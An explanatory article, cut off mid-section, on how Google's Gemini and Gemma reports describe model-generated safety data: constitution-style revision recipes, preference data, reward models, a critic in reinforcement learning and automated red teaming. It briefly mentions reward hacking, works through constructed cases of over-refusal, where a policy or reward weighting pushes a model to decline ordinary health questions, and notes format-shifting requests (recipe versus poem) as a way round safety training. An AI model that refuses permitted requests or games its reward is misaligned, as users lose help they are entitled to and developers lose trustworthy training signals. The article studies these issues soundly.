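# Model-generated safety data in Google's Gemini and Gemma reports

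## How generated data enters safety training

Model-generated safety data is training material that a language model has written or judged, and that developers use to train a model to follow their rules on harmful content. It includes prompts that invite a harmful answer, acceptable responses to them, and judgments of which of several responses is best. Google uses such data to train Gemini, the family of models behind its chat assistant and developer services. Google describes Gemma's training more briefly, but its descriptions suggest that it does the same there. Gemma is a family of smaller models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Most of the evidence is in Google's technical reports, which describe at length how it built and tested a model, and in its model cards, which are short, standardised documents on a model's data, tests and limits.

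Developers use models for this work mainly because human labor is slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that the usual method takes at least tens of thousands of human labels, and that changing the objective means collecting new ones. It also warns that using models instead automates decisions about how a model should behave, and may well obscure those decisions.

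### The stages of safety training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones, so developers train it further in post-training. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to follow the developer's safety policy, which is a set of written rules, grouped by category of harm, on what its models must not produce. For Gemini 1.0, those categories included child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content such as guidance on making weapons.

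*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0, describes a training sequence that is common in the industry. It starts with a set of prompts, each consisting of what the user types and any earlier turns of the conversation. The choice of prompts affects every later stage, because all of them use the same set. For safety training, the set must include adversarial queries, which are prompts likely to draw a policy-violating response from an unprotected model. These are only a small share of what users send, so developers have to seek them out or create them.

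The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair each prompt with an example response and train the model to imitate the response. The example for an adversarial query might be a refusal, a warning, or an answer to the harmless part of the question. Refusing every request would satisfy the safety policy, but Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and useless. A milder form of this fault is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the policy allows.

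SFT shows the model one acceptable answer but not how other answers compare. Preference data provide that comparison. Developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one a judge thinks better. The Gemini Team observes that, for many tasks, people find it easier to rank responses than to write an ideal one. The team also found that the usefulness of the ratings depends heavily on which prompts are used and how the candidate responses are sampled.

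Ratings cover only the responses that someone has rated, and the next stage needs a score for any response at all. Developers therefore train a reward model on the preference data. For the first Gemma models, according to *Gemma* (2024), Google used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

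P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore reflect whatever the judges consistently favoured, including anything they favoured by mistake.

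The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward model has learned from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model can find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. The Gemini Team describes a loop in which new data and evaluation improve the reward model while reinforcement learning pushes it to its limits.

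### Where a model can take over from a person

A model can do three jobs in this sequence in place of a person: writing the query, writing or revising the response, and judging the response.

Developers can have a model write adversarial queries by showing it a few examples, or by giving it a category of harm and asking for prompts that fall under it. The model can also write the responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Gemini Team allows either a human expert or a model to write the target response, and in some cases a person revises or reviews the model's version. All of these examples go into the same training set, and a reader can't tell from the label "synthetic" how much checking an example received.

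In preference data, "model-generated" can refer to the responses or to the judgments about them. A model normally writes the responses, even in ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues describe this setup in Anthropic's earlier human-feedback work, where each record held a prompt and two model-written responses, and a crowdworker marked the better one. That is human preference data about model-written text, and it would be AI preference data only if a model did the marking.

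One model's output can also shape another through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs or output probabilities of a larger one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that Google uses it for the smaller Gemini 2.5 models, for example. The smaller model learns from the larger one's probabilities for each next word or word fragment, and developers don't need to write a separate example of every behaviour they want to pass on.

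### Four uses of model judgment

Descriptions of judging are the easiest to misread. In each case below, a model reads a response and returns a verdict, but developers use the verdict differently.

A judge may select responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model writes several answers to one query, the judge picks the best, and developers add only that answer, paired with the query, to the training examples. The examples contain no record of the comparison.

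A judge may instead label preference pairs. Developers keep both responses and the verdict, then train a reward model on thousands of these records. Only this use of a judge produces AI-rated preference data in the strict sense. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Scoring during reinforcement learning does not use stored comparisons. The model in training writes a response, the judge grades it immediately, and the grade feeds into the next update. The critic in *Gemini 2.5* works this way, as a prompted model that grades responses against a written rubric. A reward model also scores responses at this stage, so the two are easy to confuse. The reward model's standard comes from a record of past choices, whereas the critic's comes from instructions that developers can rewrite without collecting new labels.

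Finally, a judge may grade a finished model in a test. Its verdicts go into a table of results and do not change the model's weights. Google tested Gemini 1.0 against its safety policy this way, using human annotators and automatic classifiers trained on earlier model interactions.

The effects of a judge model's errors depend on how the judge is used. Suppose a judge favors long, apologetic answers. If it grades a test, models that write such answers score too high, but nothing else changes. If it selects SFT examples, the selection will include too many of those answers. If it labels preference pairs, the reward model learns the bias and applies it to every response it later scores, including responses to prompts that weren't in the labeled pairs. If it scores responses during reinforcement learning, the bias directly affects the model being trained, though developers who notice can correct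 the rubric and continue training.

In practice, a model's judgments do not always fit neatly into one of these uses. For the first Gemma models, Google gave the same prompts to a test model and a baseline model, shuffled the answers, and had a larger model choose the one it preferred. Each verdict had the same form as a preference label, but the Gemma Team used the verdicts to choose the mixture of SFT data and tune training settings, and took the preferences for its reward model from human raters. The verdicts therefore influenced training without becoming preference data, and this use is closest to testing. Automated red teaming can also serve more than one use. Models search for prompts that make a target model fail, and other models judge the responses. This is a test at first, but the failures it finds can go into later training sets. The statement "a model evaluated the responses"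 could therefore, on its own, describe any of the four uses.

### The procedure of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in December 2022, is the clearest public example of a model doing all three jobs. The constitution is a set of written principles that a model uses to criticise, revise or choose between responses. The method has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase.

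The supervised phase starts from a helpful-only model, which the researchers had trained by RLHF only on human judgments of helpfulness and which tends to comply with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 adversarial queries. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these while trying to bait models into harmful answers, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from a few examples in its prompt.

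Each query then went through the following cycle.

1. The helpful-only model answers. In the paper's example a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose.
2. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes a critique: hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law.
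3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The revised answer advises against the plan and mentions the legal risk.

A revised answer has the same form as the original, so the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran this cycle four times for each query. They wrote 16 principles, each consisting of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction, and drew one at random for every round. Many of the principles overlap, while others target particular kinds of harm. The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

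They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the helpful-only one, on about 731,000 revised answers from all four rounds. Each training example paired the original query with a revision and left out the critiques. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers added 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people, each with two answers from the helpful-only model.

In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each adversarial query. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing responses, and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. Under one principle, it chooses the response that is less harmful and that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two letters and rescale them to add up to one. If A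 gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label becomes 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The reward model trains on these labels instead of only the chosen letter, so it also learns how strong each preference was.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before answering. The written reasoning usually clearly favors one option, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. They therefore clamped the labels to between 40 and 60 percent, so that even a confident verdict counted only as a mild preference.

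This produced 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, one per query. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model (they call it a preference model) on the combined data. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF, starting from the fine-tuned model. For this last step, models wrote another 491,142 adversarial queries and 474,300 ordinary requests to use as prompts. By then, people had written only about 6% of the adversarial queries in use.

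The abstract of the Constitutional AI paper describes the list of principles as the only human oversight. This is true only of the harm labelling, where no person marked any response as better or worse. People wrote the principles (in a fairly ad hoc way, the researchers admit), the worked examples and many of the original queries, and they supplied every judgment of helpfulness. The Gemini Team calls Google's own recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, which could describe a recipe that keeps very few of these steps.

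### The Google documents

Technical reports and model cards differ greatly in how much they can settle. A technical report may give several paragraphs to safety training. Google intends its model cards, in the words of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), to provide "essential information", and they can be very brief about data. In the card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind describes the contents of the post-training dataset in one sentence. The main documents, in order of date, are these:

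- December 2023: *Gemini*, the technical report on Gemini 1.0. Google later revised it, and the account of post-training above follows a later edition.
- 2024: the technical report on Gemini 1.5.
- March 2024: *Gemma*, the technical report on the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters.
- 2024: the technical report on Gemma 2.
- March 2025: the technical report on Gemma 3. Gemma 3n followed the same year, with a web page as its reference document.
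- July 2025: *Gemini 2.5*, a technical report that covers the Gemini 2.0 models as well.
- November 2025: the Gemini 3 Pro model card.
- February 2026: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data.
- July 2026: *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the latest of the Gemma reports.
- September 2026 onwards: the newest cards in the index that Google keeps under the title Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, among them Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) and Gemini 4 Argon (updated 13 October).

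The Gemini 1.5 report itself was not examined. All statements about it here rely on other documents, mainly *Gemini 2.5*, which describes its vetted instruction data as similar to that of Gemini 1.5.

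## The Gemini 1.0 report and its revision

Google published *Gemini* in December 2023 and has since replaced it with a longer edition under the same title. Both editions describe how the Gemini Team used language models to make safety data for Gemini 1.0. The December edition covers this in a few paragraphs on instruction tuning, the team's name for SFT and RLHF together. The revised edition covers it in a longer section on mitigation, with parts on adversarial queries, SFT, preference data and special cases such as images.

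### The date of the revision

In the December edition, the team promised more detail in an upcoming report. On 8 February 2024, Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and launched Gemini Advanced, a paid version that ran on Ultra 1.0, the largest of the first Gemini models. The announcement, *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024), directed readers to an "updated Gemini Technical Report" for more detail.

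The revised edition uses both new product names, so Google is unlikely to have published it before that day. About two months later, in April 2024, Google posted a revised version on a public preprint server. The new safety section therefore most likely dates from some time between February and April 2024. Hsiao does not describe the contents of the February update, so that update may or may not have included the section.

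The copy on Google's site now carries a 2025 copyright notice. It is the revised edition, which lacks the passages the team removed.

The table lists the main differences. The team does not explain whether each one reflects a change of method or only a fuller description of the same method.

| Subject | December 2023 edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm types | About 20 | About 20, based on the safety policies |
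| Sources of adversarial queries | People; language models given keywords | People; language models given policy-based instructions and keywords; automated red teaming |
| Safety responses for SFT | Mostly from the constitution recipe | From people and from the constitution recipe |
| Chain-of-thought recipes | Not mentioned | Introduced to cover new kinds of query |
| Safety data with images | No separate data mentioned | Separate SFT datasets |
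| Reward model | Several heads with weighted scores | Safety-specific preferences in a general training mixture |
| Evidence of success | A claim about Gemini Pro, without figures | One before-and-after example |
| Text prompts for safety tests | Origin not described | Model-generated, in 12 languages |

### Where the adversarial queries came from

Both editions start from a list of about 20 harm types, which the team applied across many use cases. The team did not print the list, but gave three examples. Hate speech and suggesting dangerous behaviour appear in both editions, while the third example changed from "providing medical advice" to "providing ungrounded medical advice". The first wording arguably makes it harmful for a model to tell someone with a cold to rest and drink water, whereas the second covers only advice that lacks a sound basis.

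Use cases matter because a model that declines a request in one setting may comply in another. For example, it might refuse to insult an ethnic group when a user asks directly, but write the same insult as dialogue for a story. A dataset that covers each harm type in only one setting would miss such differences.

In the December edition, policy experts and machine-learning engineers wrote some of the queries by hand, and language models wrote the rest from seeds, which are topical keywords that steer the model towards a subject. Without seeds, a model given the same instruction many times tends to return to the same few ideas.

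The revised edition describes both sources in more detail. The experts and engineers based their queries on failures they had observed in models, and the language models received policy-based instructions along with the keywords. In the team's example, the policy is "hate speech" and the keywords describe a specific demographic group. The instruction specifies the kind of violation, and developers can change the keywords to produce queries about many groups under one policy. The language models may also have received such instructions in 2023, since the December edition covers the whole method in half a sentence and could have omitted them.

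The revised edition also adds a third source, automated red teaming. The team collected queries that had triggered policy-violating responses during model evaluations. These have an advantage over queries written from keywords because each one has already made a model fail. The model may already handle a keyword-based query well, even if the query looks dangerous. But red teaming can collect only the failures that the search finds and the judge recognises. The team describes the method in a single line and doesn't explain how the search worked or what judged the responses.

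Neither edition gives the number of queries or the share that models wrote, and neither identifies the models beyond calling them highly capable. Bai and colleagues published exact counts for Anthropic's equivalent data.

### How the response recipe works

In the December edition, the team ran the adversarial queries through Gemini models and analysed the answers in side-by-side evaluations, which compare two responses to the same query. It then made additional SFT data for the areas where it had detected risks. The revised edition goes directly from the queries to the SFT data, although some of its queries already come from observed failures.

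To write responses at scale, according to the December edition of *Gemini*, the team relied heavily on a custom recipe. Both editions describe the recipe in nearly the same words, and it has these parts:

1. The developers start with an adversarial query that belongs to a known harm type.
2. They insert a variant of Google's content policy into a language model's prompt. This policy text is the constitution.
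3. The model revises a response to the query in light of the policy.
4. The model chooses between several candidate responses.
5. The resulting response goes into the SFT data as the example answer to the query.

The description does not make clear whether, in steps 3 and 4, the model revised several responses and then chose the best, or chose one response and then revised it. The team also does not state how many responses the model compared, how many times it revised each one, or whether people checked the results.

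The team relied on the model's zero-shot reasoning, meaning that the model follows instructions without seeing solved examples. When Google changes a policy, developers can quickly edit the prompt and generate new responses without first writing example answers. However, the policy text has to contain all of the guidance. Bai and colleagues had needed worked examples in their prompts, but by late 2023 Google was using stronger models and may have managed without them.

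The recipe differs from Constitutional AI in two further ways. Google matched the constitution to the type of query instead of drawing principles at random. According to both editions, it also used the choice between responses to select SFT examples for the model to imitate, rather than to label pairs for a reward model. On the published evidence, the recipe did not produce AI-rated preference data.

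The revised edition adds that the SFT data included "human collections", presumably responses that people wrote or selected. It gives no proportions, and it omits the earlier statement that the team relied heavily on the recipe. People may have done more of the work by 2024, or the team may only have described the human role more fully.

### Why each type of query has its own constitution

The team describes only one constitution in any detail, and it concerns controversial subjects such as elections. It encourages the model to avoid taking sides and to adopt a neutral point of view. The rule covers how the model discusses these subjects and forbids no particular content, so a model that follows it can still discuss every candidate and party.

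The same neutrality that suits a question about which party to vote for would be dangerous in an answer about whether bleach cures infections. Google's wider guidelines in the revised edition make this distinction by prioritizing neutral answers grounded in authoritative, consensus facts, and several perspectives where no consensus exists. A reviser that receives the wrong constitution could therefore turn a good response into a bad one, so the recipe depends on sorting queries correctly by type. The type is already known when a model wrote the query for a particular policy, but a query from red teaming may need classifying first, and a single query can fall under two types.

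### A constructed example: a request for medical advice

The query, policy text and responses in the following example are invented to show how the recipe could work, and none of them comes from Google.

A user has slept badly for a week and asks which herbal supplement will fix the problem and how much to take. The query falls under ungrounded medical advice. The developers insert a policy variant that forbids unsupported health claims and doses but allows well-established general information.

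The model's initial response recommends a particular herb, promises results within two nights and gives a dose. The model then reads the policy and writes two revisions:

- Candidate A declines to discuss health and suggests seeing a doctor.
- Candidate B explains that the evidence for most herbal sleep remedies is weak. It suggests regular bedtimes and less caffeine, and recommends asking a pharmacist before combining a supplement with other medicines. It also advises seeing a doctor if the trouble lasts.

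Both candidates satisfy the policy. When the model compares them, it should choose B, because B also helps the user. Developers would then pair the original query with B in the SFT data. If they follow Anthropic's practice, they leave out the policy text and the rejected drafts. The trained model then learns to answer like B without the policy in its prompt.

Suppose instead that the policy variant forbids all medical advice. Candidate B now breaks the rule because it recommends changes to the user's habits, so the model chooses A. A model trained on enough such examples would decline ordinary health questions. So the wording of the constitution can cause over-refusal even when the model choosing between candidates applies it perfectly.

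The example also depends on the model's medical knowledge, because the reviser has to identify a claim as ungrounded before it can remove it. If the reviser wrongly treats the herb as effective, it may leave the promise in place, and the policy text cannot correct that error. The team does not mention giving the reviser access to medical sources.

### Reasoning about policies instead of examples

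In the revised edition, the Gemini Team describes two difficulties it had with safety fine-tuning. One is balancing harmlessness with helpfulness, which a bare refusal fails to do.

The other difficulty is that new kinds of harmful query keep appearing. Developers want to fix each one quickly, and they want the fix to work for related queries they haven't seen. The team reports that it is often hard to do both. Developers can add examples of a new trick to the SFT data within days, but the model may learn only the surface features of those examples. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions when users ask for them as a recipe. After training on fifty examples of this, it might refuse to write the instructions as a recipe but still write them as a poem.

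The team responded by introducing "more advanced chain-of-thought recipes" based on the safety policies. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. The team said it wanted models to work with the concepts in the policies rather than with individual examples of harm. In the recipe and poem examples above, the model would reason that the request seeks instructions for something dangerous, which the policy forbids in any format.

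The team does not explain where this reasoning took place. It may have helped a model to write better responses for the SFT data and then been discarded, in which case Gemini would have learned only from the better examples. Or it may have been included in the training examples, so that Gemini itself learned to reason this way and could apply the procedure to new queries. The team found the recipes worthwhile but gives no results for them.

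### Images and languages

The team observed that SFT data made from text-only queries was ineffective against adversarial queries that combined text and images, and it created separate multimodal datasets for them. Elsewhere, the revised edition describes tests in which models given adversarial images and questions could produce captions that violated the policy. This finding led the team to pursue dedicated measures for images.

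This failure is a notable limit of the text recipe, because the policy is the same for text and images, and a model that had learned its concepts might be expected to apply them to both. One possible reason is that the harm in such a query often lies in the combination of text and image. The question "How do I make this?" is harmless beside a photograph of a cake but may not be beside a photograph of a weapon. A model trained only on text has seen no examples in which an image turns harmless words into a harmful request. The team does not explain the failure or state whether people or models wrote the responses in the multimodal datasets.

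For other countries and languages, the team asked local experts to identify important topics for generating SFT data. Hate speech in Japanese differs from hate speech in American English in its vocabulary and in the groups it is likely to target, so translating English queries would miss those groups.

Google used automatic translation in its general post-training data for the Gemini models it offers to developers, and it described its quality checks on that data precisely. The team first filtered out pairs of prompts and responses that make little sense in translation, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter. At least three human raters then judged each translated pair, and the team kept the pair only if a majority found the translation accurate. Neither edition contains a comparable account of checks on the responses from the constitution recipe.

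### The flat-Earth landing page

The revised edition includes one real example of the effect of safety work. In it, a user asks for help with a landing page that states the Earth is flat, has good imagery and looks credible.

An earlier version of Bard, running on Google's older PaLM 2 model, complied, proposing a headline about debunking the myth of a round planet and a map of the flat Earth. Its sample text described a disc surrounded by a wall of ice, with stars projected onto a solid dome. It also explained its choices, recommending one paragraph because its scientific terms would make the theory seem more credible.

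The newer response came from Gemini with access to Gemini Pro, which the team labels "better-mitigated". It calls the project ethically questionable, points out that overwhelming evidence has disproved the theory, and warns that misinformation can do harm. It then suggests reading reliable sources such as NASA. If the page is satirical or fictional, it recommends humour, exaggeration and clear disclaimers.

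The team describes the newer response as both safer and more helpful. It is clearly safer by the standard of consensus facts, since it no longer supplies persuasive false claims. Whether it is more helpful depends on the user. It gives better information to someone who sincerely wonders about the shape of the Earth, but a user who wants a parody gets advice about parody and no page. The policy presumably allows a parody page, and a clearly satirical draft would have served that user better. Some readers will also find the newer response preachy.

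The example has a more basic weakness as evidence about model-generated data, because the two responses come from different underlying models. The improvement could therefore reflect Gemini Pro's general abilities, its safety training, or changes to the product around it. The team does not claim that the constitution recipe produced the newer response, and does not assign the query to any of its roughly 20 harm types.

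### Who supplied the preferences

After SFT, the Gemini Team applied RLHF to the adversarial queries as well. According to the revised edition of *Gemini*, the team selected queries and model responses based on the patterns in which the model had lost, presumably in comparisons with other responses, and on the overall list of safety policies. It then collected safety-specific preference data and added them to the reward model's general training mixture.

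The safety section does not identify who or what made these judgments. In Section 6 of the revised edition, which covers post-training in general, the team writes that human raters compare candidate responses. Hsiao likewise describes the reinforcement learning behind Gemini Advanced as based on human feedback. The most reasonable reading is that people made the safety judgments too. Models wrote the responses and may have written many of the queries, but nothing in the revised edition indicates that a model decided which response was better.

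This limits the role of model judgment in Gemini 1.0. A model's choices shaped the examples that Gemini imitated, but the scores in reinforcement learning depended on people's choices. If the constitution recipe favoured stiff or evasive answers, human raters could mark them down at the next stage. They could correct only the faults they noticed and disliked, and only on the prompts that the team gave them.

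### The multi-headed reward model

The December edition has a different emphasis in its account of preferences. It describes a "multi-headed" reward model and a weighted sum of reward scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. A multi-headed model is a single network with several outputs, each of which measures a different quality of the same response. The team gives no formula, but the description corresponds to

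R(x, y) = w_H · r_H(x, y) + w_F · r_F(x, y) + w_S · r_S(x, y).

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. r_H, r_F and r_S are the scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, and the weights w_H, w_F and w_S set how much each score counts. The sum R is a single number, as reinforcement learning requires.

The weights decide how the model resolves conflicts between the qualities. Take the constructed sleep question again, and suppose that the reward model gives these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which are also invented:

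| Response | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | R with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | R with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a herb and a dose | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Declines to discuss health | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Gives grounded general advice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With the first set of weights, the grounded advice scores much higher. With the second, the refusal scores slightly higher because its small advantage in safety outweighs its large disadvantage in helpfulness. Reinforcement learning would then push the model towards refusing, even though every individual score is reasonable. A developer can correct this by changing the weights, without collecting new ratings. With a single overall score, the trade-off is implicit in the raters' choices and harder to adjust.

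The team also found it critical to balance the reward model's training data between refusals made for safety reasons and helpful responses. If nearly all the examples rewarded refusals, the reward model could learn to score the words "I cannot help with that" highly regardless of the request.

The same passage describes how the team set the proportions of its training data. The team tried different mixtures on smaller models, measured helpfulness and harm, and found that the results carried over well to larger ones. It also found that data quality mattered more than quantity, especially for larger models. This is somewhat relevant to generated data, since the main appeal of using a model to write data is that it can produce a lot of text with little effort.

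The revised edition's safety section does not describe the heads, the weights or the balance of refusals. It mentions an overall mixture for the reward model, which is consistent with a model that has one output or several. It is unclear from the wording whether Google changed the design for the later models or only left out the detail.

### What the revision dropped

The most important omission from the revision is the team's claim, in the December edition, that the constitution recipe was effective. The team had written that, in Gemini Pro, the overall recipe mitigated a majority of the identified text harms "without any perceptible decrease on response helpfulness". It gave no figures and did not explain how it had measured a perceptible decrease.

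In the December edition, Google compared Gemini Pro with a version that had not been trained for factual accuracy. On one test set, 7.9% of responses were inaccurate without that training, compared with 3.4% at the final stage of instruction tuning. The safety recipe was published without a comparison of this kind.

The revised edition replaces the old claim with a description of method. The team assesses its safety work by looking at how safety improves over time and by comparing conversational agents built on the mitigated model with unmitigated models. During development, the team relies heavily on internal sets of adversarial queries. The flat-Earth example follows as an illustration.

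The removal is not a retraction. The team may have dropped the sentence because it concerned Gemini Pro, while the revised section covers Gemini Advanced and Ultra. The current edition contains no claim that the constitution recipe, on its own, reduced harm or preserved helpfulness, so anyone who cites that result is citing the December 2023 edition.

### Generated prompts for testing

Google also used models to write the prompts for its safety tests. For text, the team developed adversarial prompts in 12 languages, covering uses from code generation to text editing. Human testers collected and verified seeds for each policy category, and a highly capable language model expanded them into full prompts. The team then filtered and rewrote the prompts over several rounds, with human review. Google is more explicit about human checks for these test prompts than for the training data.

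After the review, the team split the prompts into two sets. Developers use the development set while building a model, and can change the training when the results are poor. A group outside the development team runs the assurance set for governance and review, usually at the end of an important stage. Developers do not train or tune the model on this held-out set, and they receive only high-level findings from it, such as a weakness in a particular policy area.

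The split helps reveal overfitting, since a model adjusted repeatedly until it passes a fixed set of prompts may learn those prompts and still fail on held-out ones. It is less effective against patterns that both sets share, and here both came from the same pool of generated prompts. If the generator favoured long, grammatical requests, for instance, neither set would test how the model handles short, misspelled ones. Seeds from human testers and the later rewriting reduce this risk but don't remove it.

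Generated training queries could make the problem worse. Google used language models with seeds to write both training queries and test prompts. If the same model wrote both, Gemini would be trained and tested on that model's queries, and its scores could overstate its safety with real users. The team does not name either generator, so the size of this effect is unknown.

For some tests, the team had people write the prompts. Child-safety experts developed the adversarial prompts on child safety. For image tests, experienced content moderators found the pictures and wrote the questions, because the team thought adversarial image generation might not capture the variety of what users upload. More than 1,000 Google employees in an internal testing community helped assemble the video prompts.

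The team built separate test sets for Gemini Advanced from earlier red teaming, expert advice and real-world data. In some cases language models produced additional test items, which safety specialists reviewed. Google employees also tested the product directly, with 164 people in 24 countries submitting more than 1,400 queries and conversations. They could follow up on suspicious answers and draw on what they knew of their own countries, though a language model could write that many prompts in minutes.

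## The Gemini 2.5 report: critics and automated red teaming

*Gemini 2.5* covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, and the older 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. The Gemini Team describes one safety-training process for all four, which differs from Gemini 1.0's in two main ways. During reinforcement learning, a model now grades responses alongside a reward model trained on human choices. Automated red teaming, which had a single line in the revised Gemini 1.0 report, now has its own section and supplies both tests and training data. The June and July 2025 editions give the same account, with trivial differences in wording.

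### Violations and needless refusals

The team starts from two lists, one of things Gemini must not do and one of things it should do.

The safety policy covers child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. The team introduces these six categories with the word "including", so there may be others, and does not explain how they relate to the roughly 20 harm types of Gemini 1.0. The team had already narrowed the medical rule once for Gemini 1.0, and the rule now applies only to advice that contradicts consensus. A judge can check an answer against a consensus more easily than decide whether it is grounded, but the rule gives little guidance where doctors disagree.

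The other list, which the team calls "desiderata", has two entries:

- **Help the user.** The model should fulfil the request, and refuse only if no response could serve the user's goals without violating the policy.
- **Assume good intent.** If the model has to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without guessing at the user's motives.

Under these rules, a needless refusal is a failure, just like a violation. A data-generation process that checks only for violations will mostly produce examples of the model refusing. The team builds metrics from both lists and usually turns them into automated tests, which guide work on each new version of the model.

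### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, the team gets its adversarial queries from people who talk to the model and look for harmful behaviour, and from existing models and tools that probe it for weaknesses. The team aims to cover every safety policy across the model's common uses, as it did for Gemini 1.0.

When a response needs improvement, the team revises it using a mixture of human work and "custom data generation recipes loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". The Gemini 1.0 report uses almost the same phrase, then describes the constitution recipe. *Gemini 2.5* mentions neither constitutions nor a choice between candidate responses, and it refers to "recipes" in the plural. Google may still use the old recipe, perhaps alongside others, or it may have replaced it with something only loosely connected to the original method.

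The team may have more than one because it now revises responses both when the model violated the policy and when it refused although a helpful and acceptable answer existed. A reviser can use a content policy to decide what to take out of a response, but the policy is much less useful for repairing a refusal, where the reviser has to write a new answer and needs to know what is allowed.

Two invented queries show how the corrections can work together. A history student asks how propaganda posters of the 1930s dehumanised minorities, and the model refuses because the subject is hateful. The revised response explains the posters' techniques and their effects. Another user asks for a new poster in the same style, aimed at a minority today, and the model writes one. The revised response declines and offers to discuss the historical posters instead. If the SFT data contained only the second correction,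 the model might learn to avoid the subject altogether. Including both gives it a better chance of learning to explain hateful propaganda without producing it.

The team repeats this process over successive versions of the model. It also runs automated tests of safety and other abilities to catch corrections that make something else worse. These tests measure the whole model after training, so they can show that a batch of new data made the model worse but not which examples were bad. The team does not state whether people check the responses a recipe has revised.

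### Human preferences in the reward model

The team calls its next stage "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL\*F. The reward comes from both a reward model and a critic.

The reward model, called the Data Reward Model, learns from human preference data. Developers first collect prompts from conversations between a person and a model, or between two models. They then use data generation recipes to obtain a representative sample of the model's possible responses. People give feedback on these responses, often by comparing several answers to the same query. The reward model "amortizes" these judgments by applying them to responses that nobody has rated.

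The sampling step limits which preferences raters can express. If every sampled response to a question about medicines is a refusal, raters can only choose the best refusal and cannot record that they would have preferred an answer.

The Gemini 2.5 report states that people judge the responses in the preference data, a point that the safety section of the Gemini 1.0 report left open. On the published evidence, Google did not train Gemini 2.5's reward model on AI-rated preference data, and RL\*F is not reinforcement learning from AI feedback in the strict sense.

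Another passage in the report makes this slightly less certain. The general account of post-training describes using the model itself to assist with SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, which allowed "more efficient and nuanced quality control". A model might, for example, find and remove careless or inconsistent human ratings, which would give it some influence over the preference data without making it a rater. The report gives no details of this work.

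### The critic

The critic is a prompted model that grades responses against a written rubric. In Gemini 1.0, as far as the published account shows, a model's judgment affected only the examples that Gemini imitated. The critic's grades are part of the reward, so they affect every update that uses that reward.

The Gemini 2.5 report does not identify the critic. When Google (2025) announced new Gemini 2.0 models in February 2025, it described reinforcement learning techniques that "use Gemini itself to critique its responses". The critic for the 2.0 models was therefore very probably a Gemini model, and it is reasonable to assume the same for 2.5. Google claimed that the technique gave more accurate and targeted feedback and improved the handling of sensitive prompts, but published no figures with the claim.

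According to the team, critics need no additional data, and developers can work on the rubric offline. This probably means that developers can grade existing responses with a new version of the rubric and see which grades change before they use that version in training.

It is unclear how the team combines the critic's grade with the reward model's score, and the method could make a large difference. Suppose both score responses from 0 to 1. An appealing answer that breaks the policy gets 0.9 from the reward model and 0.1 from the critic, while a dull but acceptable answer gets 0.4 and 0.7. If the reward is the average, the acceptable answer wins by 0.55 to 0.50, but it would lose if the reward model gave it less than 0.3. If a critic's grade below 0.2 instead sets the whole reward to zero, the violation earns nothing however appealing it is, but neither does a good answer that the critic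 wrongly grades below 0.2.

Google also uses the word "critic" for a different system. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a "User Alignment Critic" in Chrome that reviews the actions an AI agent proposes and vetoes those that don't match what the user wants. This critic runs while people use the product and, by Google's description, has no part in training Gemini.

### A constructed rubric

Google has not published any of its rubrics. The one below is invented to show how a critic's grade differs from a human preference label.

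A user who is about to clean a bathroom asks which cleaning products should never be mixed. The question mentions a danger, but the answer is ordinary safety information and the policy allows it. The rubric has three rules:

1. A response that violates the safety policy gets a grade of 0, whatever its other qualities.
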